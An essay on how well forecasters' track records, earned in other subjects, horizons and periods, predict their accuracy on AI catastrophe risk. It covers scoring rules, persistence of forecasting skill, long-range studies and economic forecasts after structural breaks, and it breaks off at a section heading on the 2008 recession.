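# Judging forecasters of AI risk when their track records come from a different regime

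## What is a track record, and what is a change of regime?

A forecast of AI risk is the probability someone assigns to AI causing a harmful outcome, such as human extinction or the lasting loss of human control over AI systems, by a certain date. These forecasts differ widely, even among people who have forecast other things well. One common way to choose between them is to compare track records, meaning each person's scored predictions on questions whose answers are now known. But nearly all of those questions were about something other than an AI catastrophe. They covered other subjects, closed within a year or two, or date from years when AI development worked differently.

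Two estimates from 2022 show how far apart forecasters with good records can be. In September, Samotsvety (2022), a group recruited mostly from people with strong results on public forecasting sites, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Between June and October, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from specialists and from "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since people could survive an AI takeover, but most of it probably doesn't. Even within Samotsvety, the eleven individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

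Nuño Sempere, a co-founder of Samotsvety, points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that many of the questions people care about most resolve too late for the answer to be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends instead scoring forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months away and using the results to weight their longer forecasts. Whether that works depends on how well forecasters' scores on one kind of question predict their accuracy on another.

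The people in these comparisons are either superforecasters or specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses "superforecaster" for someone who either finished a season of a US intelligence-sponsored tournament in the top 2% for accuracy or later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasts. The tournament ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), its questions covered world politics, economics and security, and stayed open for weeks or months. The panel described in the first paper, known as LEAP, has 339 specialists: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy experts. They were chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them, without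 regard to their past accuracy. The two groups overlap a little. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety had a few superforecasters as well as about five people with some AI expertise.

### From a probability to a score

A track record is built from questions that each have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. The forecaster gives a probability for each event, and after the deadline someone records a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the recorded outcome, averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a particular exam by December. The score for that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if a system passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if none does. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

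The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The same 80% forecast scores −0.22 if a system passes and −1.61 if none does. The two scores treat moderate forecasts similarly but differ on extreme ones.

| Probability given to "yes" | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if yes | Log, if no |
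|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

Metaculus, a forecasting site that bases its rankings on the log score, uses the last two log-score pairs as a warning in its *Scores FAQ*. Going from 99% to 99.9% barely improves the score when the forecast is right but lowers it by 2.3 points when the forecast is wrong. On the Brier scale, the same step worsens the score of a wrong forecast by less than 0.02. The choice of scoring rule matters for AI risk because much of the disagreement is between very small probabilities. Someone who gives a disaster 1% and someone who gives it 0.1% will have nearly identical Brier scores whether or not it happens.

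Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. Some plausible rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they placed on the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 under that rule, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast has the better average, −0.45 against −0.54.

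Calibration is a separate check of whether events happen as often as a forecaster said they would. If about one in ten of the events she gave a 10% chance happened, and her forecasts at other levels match as well, she is well calibrated. Calibration is useful but easy to overrate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, though her forecasts don't distinguish between the candidates. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. She is less well calibrated, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her Brier score is better, at roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099, and her forecasts are more informative about who the next pope will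 be.

### Why a good year flatters everyone

A raw score depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions. If a share *b* of events happens, a forecaster who knows only that share and gives it as the probability every time has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That score is 0.0475 in a quiet year, when 5% of the events people ask about happen, and 0.25 in a year when half of them do.

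Suppose one forecaster made predictions only in the quiet year. He answered 5% to every question and scored 0.0475, the same as everyone else who knew the base rate. A second forecaster made predictions only in the turbulent year and scored 0.15, while her rivals scored 0.25. His raw score looks about three times as good as hers, even though he added nothing to common knowledge and she beat her rivals by 0.10.

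A single average can also mislead within one period. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips gets an average score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no skill on the rare events but a moderate edge on the coin flips gets about 0.10. This is a problem when judging forecasters of catastrophic risk, because the events that matter there are rare.

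There is also the matter of who picks the questions. On open platforms forecasters choose what to answer, and, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes, they could lower their Brier scores just by choosing easy ones. The usual remedy is relative accuracy, which compares each forecast with what others said on the same question, ideally at the same time. There are several ways to do it:

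- Karvetski and colleagues subtract a forecaster's Brier score from that of the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people. A positive number means that the forecaster beat the crowd of that moment; 43% of the forecasts in their tournament sample did.
- *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) rescales the scores for each question on each day so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. (Its raw Brier scores run from 0 to 2, on a formula that adds up the error for every possible answer, so even the unadjusted numbers need care.)
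- Metaculus averages the differences between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, which makes the results on each question add up to zero.
- ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasting systems, estimates how hard each question was and corrects the Brier score by that amount, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains.

Measuring accuracy relative to a crowd removes the advantage of an easy year, but the result is only as informative as the crowd. A forecaster can rank first among people who all made the same large mistake, and a rank earned against casual participants is weaker evidence of skill than the same rank earned against professionals. Relative scores make it fairer to compare people who forecast in different years against different crowds, but the comparison is still inexact.

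Forecasts about the same period also tend to be right or wrong together. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who picks a winner for the 2024 US presidential election, treats the guess as certain, and answers every political question for 2025 accordingly. If the election odds are even, this produces a brilliant record half the time, though the record rests largely on one guess even if it contains a hundred questions. They advise testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different dates, so that no single hidden condition decides the result.

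### Regimes and breaks

An election is an unstated condition that is fairly easy to notice. Other unstated conditions last for years, and forecasters come to assume them without noticing. A regime is a period in which the process that produces outcomes stays roughly the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that process, after which relations estimated from earlier data no longer hold.

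A forecaster predicts passenger numbers on a ferry between two towns. She knows how population, school holidays and fuel prices affect them, and for ten years her errors are small. A storm that stops the boats for a week is a bad surprise, but the regime is the same and her methods work again the week after. Then a bridge opens between the towns, and the regime changes. Passenger numbers fall and stay low (economists call a break that moves the average level or growth rate a location shift), and holidays no longer affect the ferry as they did. Her habits of checking her figures and changing her mind when the data change are still useful, but her sense of what a normal August looks like is now out of date.

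Sempere suspects that technology forecasters may have adapted to a long stretch of comparative technological stagnation, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions, and forecasters who follow it rise in the rankings. He offers no data for this conjecture. If he is right, two forecasters with equal scores could perform very differently after a change of regime, depending on how much of each score came from the rule.

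AI development has changed character several times since 2020, and each change altered the forecaster's task.

From about 2020, developers trained very large language models on general text and found that performance rose across many tasks as the models grew. Past rates of progress on a test became a poor guide to the next few years. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional superforecasters predict future scores on two hard tests, including MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The actual MATH score was higher than they had thought likely, in what Steinhardt called "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

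Several much-quoted sets of forecasts were complete before ChatGPT brought chatbots to the general public in late November 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in the middle of that year. The Samotsvety estimates and the XPT date from the same months. The people who made these forecasts had not yet seen the public take up chatbots, or the investment and political attention that followed.

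Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in late 2024. Before then, scores on one difficult benchmark had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that many people therefore expected meaningful progress to take years. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) covers a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model while the survey was open, so early and late respondents had different evidence.

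In 2025 and 2026 the important systems were increasingly autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Forecasters began to predict these systems' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median specialist expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

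How sharp these breaks were depends on what you measure. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a smooth trend that continued through the arrival of chatbots. Somebody extrapolating that trend would have noticed no break in 2022, even though there was an obvious one in public use of AI. The four dates are best taken as markers of when a forecaster's old habits became risky, not as proven breaks in every aspect of AI.

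### Four gaps between a record and the question

A record can therefore be remote from the question of AI catastrophe in subject and time horizon as well as in period. Knowing how coalition talks or border disputes usually end may be of little help in forecasting machine learning. The superforecasters in the XPT had earned their reputation on questions of up to about two years, but in the tournament they answered questions about 2100. Over a few months, "no change" is often a sound first guess and feedback arrives soon enough to correct bad habits, but neither is true over decades.

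The last gap is in the kind of outcome, since benchmark scores are published regularly, often many times a year, while a catastrophe is a single event that may never happen. Forecasts of catastrophe also depend heavily on how it is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median specialist gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figure for the same date is 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. People also react to warnings. Sempere observes that a high published estimate may lead governments to take precautions, and if no catastrophe follows, that does not show the estimate was wrong.

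Real records, including the XPT's, combine these gaps in different proportions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions now have answers, on subjects from AI benchmarks to carbon capture.

| Forecasts | Period | Subject | Time horizon | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical tournament | 2011–2015 | Politics, economics, security | Weeks or months | Mostly yes-or-no events |
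| XPT questions with known answers | 2022 | AI, energy, weapons | Up to about three years | Test scores, costs, some rare events |
| LEAP question on time horizons | Spring 2026 | AI | About eight months | A benchmark measurement |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any | AI and society's response to it | Decades | One event, perhaps with nobody left to score it |

The LEAP forecasts are close to the present in period and subject but very far from a catastrophe in horizon and outcome. A superforecaster's older record is distant in period and subject too, though it may include more practice with wars and other abrupt events. No single body of evidence covers all four gaps. We can learn about the subject and horizon gaps from tournaments that follow the same people from year to year, about the period gap from economic forecasts made before and after a break, and about the outcome gap from what happened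 to people who correctly predicted a crash or a pandemic. Scored forecasts of AI are the closest in subject and now span enough years to show how a change of period affects accuracy, but they have still mostly been scored against benchmark results.

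## Does forecasting skill last, and does it carry over to new subjects and longer horizons?

The easiest test for a track record to pass is predicting the same person's score on similar questions the next year. Even here it can predict poorly, because every score reflects both skill and luck, and the top scorer has usually been lucky as well as skilled.

Suppose 1,000 people each call 100 tosses of a fair coin. The average person gets 50 right, and the best of the thousand gets about 66. None of them has any skill, so we should expect the winner to get 50 next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens in a milder form when skill is real. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, someone who finishes three standard deviations above the average will typically finish one and a half above it in the next round, which is still much better than most people but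 probably not enough to win again.

Researchers estimate how much of a score is luck by correlating forecasters' scores in one season with their scores in the next. Luck doesn't carry over between seasons, so only lasting differences between people can make the two sets of scores agree. A correlation of 0 means that the first season's scores don't help predict the second's, and 1 means that everyone keeps the same relative position. In between, the correlation is roughly the fraction of a forecaster's lead that we should expect to last into the second season (0.5 in the example above). The correlation doesn't show why a difference lasts, because someone who has better teammates or more free time than everyone else in both seasons will also score well twice.

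### From one tournament season to the next

Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team of volunteers and academics that won the US intelligence tournament of 2011–2015. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years, and found that accurate people tended to stay accurate. Himmelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, reached the same conclusion using two seasons of tournament data.

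Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives two figures from *Superforecasting*, which the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner. Accuracy in one year correlated 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. That 70% is higher than the correlation would suggest. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate 0.65 from year to year, only about 27% of one year's superforecasters, the top 2%, should finish in the top 2% the next year. For 70% to keep the status, either the standard was easier in the second year or something helped them.

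According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project put the first year's best performers together in elite teams, whose members were more likely than other people to share news and ask each other questions. The project's paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not show the expected regression to the mean two years in a row. The teams probably made up for some first-year luck that ran out, so this result doesn't prove that luck played little part in the first year. Training in probability is a less likely explanation, because Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters randomly assigned to receive it with 199 who were not, and the two groups were almost equally accurate over three seasons.

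Karvetski and colleagues also give the most detailed correlations. They linked each season to the next for forecasters with at least five scored questions in the first and at least five forecasts with written reasons in the second, which gave 990 cases. Accuracy in one season correlated 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 with accuracy in the next, for an average of 0.70. The next-best predictor they tried was the size of people's updates, at 0.57.

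The 0.70 may partly reflect how many questions people answered, because the researchers included that in their measure of accuracy. They multiplied each person's average score relative to other forecasters by the share of the season's yes-or-no questions that the person had answered. This treats an unanswered question as an average performance, so that someone with three lucky answers can't top the table. But they made the same adjustment in both seasons, and people who answer a lot of questions one year probably do so the next. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, each scoring 0.3 standard deviations above average on the questions they answer. One answers 90% of the questions and gets an adjusted score of 0.27, while the other answers 30% and gets 0.09. If both keep their habits, the first will finish well ahead in both seasons despite being no more accurate.

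Steady activity alone could not produce a correlation of 0.70. Average scores in the tournament were close to zero, so if accuracy did not persist, a busy forecaster would have good and bad seasons by chance, and the adjustment would only make that forecaster's scores vary more than other people's. However, the adjustment gives the most influence to people who answered many questions, whose averages are least affected by luck. So 0.70 is probably a somewhat high estimate of how well accuracy per question persists, and it describes regular forecasters better than occasional ones. Removing the minimum number of questions lowered the correlation substantially, while raising the minimum from five to ten made little difference.

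For single forecasts, a person's accuracy in the previous season correlated only 0.13 with how far any one of their forecasts beat the crowd's forecast at the time. Most of the gap between 0.13 and 0.70 comes from averaging. Suppose lasting skill accounts for 2.5% of the variation in scores on single questions, and luck on each question is independent. Averages over ten questions would then correlate about 0.20 between seasons, and averages over 100 questions about 0.72. The project chose its superforecasters by their rank after about nine months and more than 100 questions (Atanasov 2023). That is a much firmer basis than a few well-remembered hits, unless many of the questions depend on the same hidden condition.

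The low correlation mainly reflects how little one outcome can reveal about the person who forecast it, so skill may still matter on a single question. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, and when it does, a forecaster who correctly said 10% gets a worse score than one who carelessly said 40%, even though 10% was the better number to act on. Because one outcome reveals so little, it is hard to judge forecasters by whether an AI catastrophe happens.

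### Other subjects

Whether forecasting skill carries over to a new subject depends on what the skill consists of. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's researchers, who found that the best forecasters scored higher than the rest on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent longer deliberating and revising. Open-mindedness and effort should help with almost any subject, but political knowledge won't help much with machine learning.

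Karvetski and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that part of the skill is general. They had a language model rate forecasters' written reasons on features such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence, and fitted a formula that predicted accuracy from the ratings. The formula's predictions correlated 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy in the geopolitical tournament and 0.46 in a separate study where people estimated quantities instead of the chances of yes-or-no events. Much the same habits of reasoning were associated with accuracy in both studies, although this comparison does not follow the same people from one subject to another.

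The bolder claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% has much less support than its popularity implies, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research. The analysts could read classified material, so such a result would suggest that general skill makes up for a lack of inside knowledge. The claim relies on a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the US government, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market for analysts, in which participants trade on events and the price serves as a probability. Both groups answered the same 139 questions in 2013 and 2014.

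The analysts' market lost to an algorithm that combined the latest forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. The algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, relevant expertise and stronger results on psychological tests, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The researchers chose it in hindsight as the most accurate of about twenty methods, though they say several others came within 2% of it. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they used their own prediction market, but the simple average of their forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market.

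Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, put the algorithm's advantage at 34.7%. But they agree that the study contains no direct comparison between superforecasters and analysts. Their closest evidence is that a year later, a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the same algorithm. It is also unclear how much the analysts knew about the questions. A commenter on the Arb review points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The questions were geopolitical, so even a clear win for the superforecasters would not have shown that the skill carries over to a new subject.

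Outside geopolitics, the evidence is thin. In the best study found in a review by technicalities and colleagues, skilled forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Another study, unpublished at the time of the review, was the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that superforecasters did better than prediction markets on central banks' interest-rate decisions, but this is the company's own analysis, and economics was already a subject in the original tournament. The reviewers also mention a contrary result from a tournament called CSET Foretell, in which the team of "top forecasters" lost heavily to a team that included one of the reviewers.

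Matching professionals in their own field is a respectable result for generalists, and it suggests that a good record is still somewhat informative when the subject changes. It is harder to judge how informative it is in machine learning. The Arb reviewers suspected, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more there, because predicting what larger models will be able to do takes some understanding of how they work.

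### Longer horizons

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that he could learn from, and mostly failed to find them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. For example, a 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a confident miss looks the same as a tentative one. There was also usually no simple baseline for comparison, so we can't tell whether a correct forecast was difficult. Even for the best-known exercises, Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers had gone back to check. Anyone who cites a long-range record from this period is therefore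 probably relying on selected examples.

The Good Judgment tournament avoided most of these problems, but most of its forecasts were made only one to six months ahead. In a footnote, Muehlhauser describes an unpublished report from the tournament that compares accuracy at different distances. It measures how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better than chance and about as well as they did at 125 days. He thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

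In the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting*, one reader objected that some of the questions asked whether something would happen by a given date. A month before the deadline of a one-year question, forecasters can look up whether the event happened in the first eleven months. Scores then improve towards the deadline even if nobody gets better at predicting the future. This is a good reason to distrust the slope of the curve, and so any extrapolation from it to ten or twenty years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that superforecasters were more accurate than ordinary forecasters a year out.

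*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the only study here with forecasts reaching 25 years ahead. It uses forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock counted people as specialists if they had worked or published extensively on the subject, which gave 15 nuclear specialists over the two rounds and nine border specialists.

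The table gives the Brier scores. The "base rate" columns give the scores of an imaginary forecaster who knew only what share of the events would happen.

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
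| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists forecast better than the others at every horizon. When a country did go nuclear within 25 years, they had given it an average probability of 72%, against 52% from the others, and they gave lower probabilities than the others when it did not. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. Tetlock's earlier results, on questions of one to five years, were mostly similar to those on borders, in that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields.

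The nuclear result is evidence of long-range skill, but it rests on few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan held its tests in 1998, a year after the second round of forecasts. Only one of the successes on the list, North Korea's 2006 test measured from the 1988 forecasts, came more than ten years after the forecast. Much of the specialists' 25-year advantage therefore comes from anticipating events that happened within ten years and from being cautious about predicting bombs in countries that never built one. The specialists may also have shared a single good idea. One forecaster in 1997 worried about South Asia and North Korea but thought that Israel and the United States would make it difficult for Middle Eastern states to get a bomb. Judging by the forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think that this was common knowledge among the specialists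 and much less so among outsiders.

The authors attributed whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, at about one country a minute, and 65% of their answers were zero. The coarse scale does little harm to Brier scores, but it makes the study a poor test of judgement about very small risks.

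In a part of the study that comes closer to the problem of AI catastrophe, Tetlock asked in 1997 for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and the others gave 13%. No one used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. (If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 on the study's combined measure.) For the next 50 years the two groups gave 29% and 30%, and for the next 100 years 40% and 42%. The specialists' better record was no help in choosing between the groups' long-range forecasts, because those forecasts were nearly the same.

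Differences between forecasters also seem less informative at long horizons. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, where a plain average did slightly better than a more complex method meant to draw out what each person knew. The paper suggests that disagreement between forecasters at that horizon is largely noise.

### What did not change between the two scores

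The season-to-season correlations come from one project, which asked the same kinds of question in the same format within a four-year period. If Sempere is right that some technology forecasters do well by assuming that things will change slowly, that assumption would have produced good scores in one quiet season and again in the next, which would have looked like lasting skill. Comparing adjacent seasons can't separate general forecasting ability from assumptions that happen to suit the period, so the 0.70 correlation is evidence that accuracy persists within a regime.

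The 25-year study covers a longer period, and its 1988 forecasts did span a break, the end of the Cold War. But only 13 people made those forecasts, four of them nuclear specialists, and the main results pool their forecasts with those from 1997. They answered questions only about nuclear weapons. Tetlock first asked about borders in 1997, six years after the Soviet Union had split into fifteen countries. Ukraine and Kazakhstan appear among the possible nuclear powers only in the 1997 round, because neither was an independent state in 1988.

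## Why do forecasts that worked before a structural break fail after it?

Economists predict the same few quantities every quarter, through oil shocks, wars and changes of government, so they have many examples of forecasts that did well for years and then failed. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that most of the worst failures come from location shifts, which are breaks that move an average level or growth rate. In the survey *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) repeats their argument that location shifts harm accuracy more than other breaks do.

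Most economic models forecast that a quantity will return to its long-run average after a disturbance. This works well while that average stays the same. But the models take this average from past data, as Clements explains in *Characterising how surveys of US macrovariables add value* (2012), so after a location shift, when the average changes, they keep forecasting a return to the old one.

### An example: growth moves from 2% to 5%

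Suppose an economy has grown by 2% a year on average, and growth then jumps to 5% and stays there. Three people forecast each year's growth in advance:

- The mean-reverting forecaster expects a figure halfway between last year's growth and 2%.
- The no-change forecaster repeats last year's growth.
- The trend forecaster expects growth to change by as much as it did last year, and in the same direction.

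The table leaves out random variation. Each error is the outcome minus the forecast, in percentage points.

| Year after the break | Growth | Mean-reverting forecast (error) | No-change forecast (error) | Trend forecast (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% (+3) | 2% (+3) | 2% (+3) |
| 2 | 5% | 3.5% (+1.5) | 5% (0) | 8% (−3) |
| 3 | 5% | 3.5% (+1.5) | 5% (0) | 5% (0) |
| 4 | 5% | 3.5% (+1.5) | 5% (0) | 5% (0) |
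| 5 | 5% | 3.5% (+1.5) | 5% (0) | 5% (0) |

Nobody sees the break coming, so all three miss by the same amount in the first year. The no-change forecaster recovers by the second year, and the trend forecaster overshoots once and then recovers. From the second year on, the mean-reverting forecaster is 1.5 points too low every year until he revises his estimate of the average. Recalculating the average from all the data shrinks the error only slowly. If he has 20 years of data from before the break, then after five years of 5% growth his average has risen only to 2.6%, and his next forecast is still 1.2 points too low.

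The no-change forecast looks much better here, but it is less accurate than the mean-reverting forecast when growth is stable. Suppose growth also varies at random from year to year, with a standard deviation of one point. Before the break, the average squared error is 1.25 for the mean-reverting forecaster, 2 for the no-change forecaster and 6 for the trend forecaster. The no-change forecaster does worse than the mean-reverting one because last year's figure includes that year's random variation. Once the first few years after the break have passed, the mean-reverting forecaster's average rises to 3.5, while the other two are again 2 and 6. The no-change forecaster therefore replaces the mean-reverting one as the forecaster with the best track record, although neither has changed method.

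The trend forecast does better when a shift is gradual. If growth climbs from 2% to 5% by one point a year, the trend forecaster is a point too low in the first year, right for the next two, and a point too high when the climb stops. The no-change forecaster is a point too low in all three years of the climb. The comparison also depends on which quantity people are forecasting, since someone who expects no change in the growth rate is extrapolating a trend in the size of the economy.

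Economists call methods like these robust devices, because they recover quickly after a break. Another is intercept correction, which keeps the model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. In the example, the mean-reverting forecaster would add 3 points to his second forecast, raising it to 6.5%, and 1.5 points to his third, raising it to 5%, which is correct. Rossi notes that the corrected forecasts vary more, because each adjustment relies on a single observation.

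Breaks have many causes, and some involve the forecasters. Rossi cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decisions depend on the policies they face, so changing a policy also changes the relationships a model has estimated. In financial markets, traders copy a successful method until it stops working, and some trading rules lost their value soon after researchers published them.

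### Why changes in slopes and variances usually do less harm

A model also contains slopes, which give the effect of one quantity on another. Suppose each point of investment above its usual level adds half a point to growth, and a structural break doubles that effect. When investment is two points above its usual level, the old model forecasts 3% growth, but actual growth is 4%. When investment is two points below, the model forecasts 1%, but actual growth is 0%. The forecasts are less accurate than before, but the errors have opposite signs and cancel out over time. If investment also settles at a new level, however, the errors all have the same sign, as they do after a location shift.

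A change in variance makes outcomes more scattered without changing the average. The best single forecast is still 2%, but a forecaster who gives it will be further off in a typical year.

Forecasts of risk are an exception. If growth follows a bell curve around 2% with a standard deviation of one point, the chance that it falls below −1% is about 0.13%. If the standard deviation doubles, the chance rises to 6.7%, about 50 times as high. This change would make existing forecasts of disasters badly wrong from the start, even though someone who forecasts only the average could overlook it for years.

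Rossi also shows that a break in a model's slopes or averages is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its accuracy. Several changes can offset one another and leave accuracy the same, and accuracy can fall because the world has become more volatile, even if the model's relations still hold. She therefore recommends testing accuracy directly, which is also the only option for human forecasters, since they rarely write down a formula.

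### Two tests for a loss of accuracy

In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) take the squared error of each new forecast and subtract the model's average squared error on the data used to build it. They call the difference the "surprise loss". If the model is as reliable as its past suggested, the surprise losses should average about zero. An average well above zero, given how much the losses normally vary, is a forecast breakdown. In the growth example, the mean-reverting forecaster's average squared error rises from 1.25 to 3.5, an average surprise loss of 2.25.

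They applied the test to the Phillips curve, which economists use to predict US inflation from unemployment. With revised data, they found that the one-year forecasts broke down while Paul Volcker ran the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. When they used only the figures available at the time, however, they found a breakdown in one-year forecasts from 1993 onwards, in the middle of Greenspan's term.

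A breakdown isn't always a reason to change the model. The mean-reverting forecaster would have the same surprise loss if average growth had stayed at 2% but its variance had risen from 1 to 2.8, and then his forecasts would need no correction. Models can also do worse on new data because they fitted the old data too closely, so Giacomini and Rossi provide an adjustment for this overfitting.

The other test, the fluctuation test, compares two forecasters' accuracy over time. Giacomini and Rossi introduced it in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010). The test averages the difference between the forecasters' squared errors over a window of fixed length, then moves the window forward one date at a time. If the average difference in any window is larger than chance would explain, allowing for the number of windows, one forecaster was better for at least part of the period.

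Rossi's survey applies the fluctuation test to the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, using monthly data that start in 1973. One forecast relies on the difference between British and American interest rates, and the other is that the exchange rate will not change. Over the whole period their average squared errors are almost identical, at 0.0249 and 0.0245, and conventional tests find no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s and lost its advantage afterwards, which the long-run averages do not reveal. According to Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, it is well known that no-change forecasts predict exchange rates better than economic models do, although some researchers claim to have found exceptions.

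Long averages can also hide errors that are in the same direction for years. Inflation forecasts from the Federal Reserve and from the private economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. Because these errors cancel out over the full period, a conventional test finds no sign of bias in either set of forecasts, while a test on shorter, moving windows detects bias in both.

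These tests work best in hindsight. Rossi calls this one of the biggest difficulties in the field, since forecasters most need to know about a break when they have only one or two observations from after it.

### The recession of 2008

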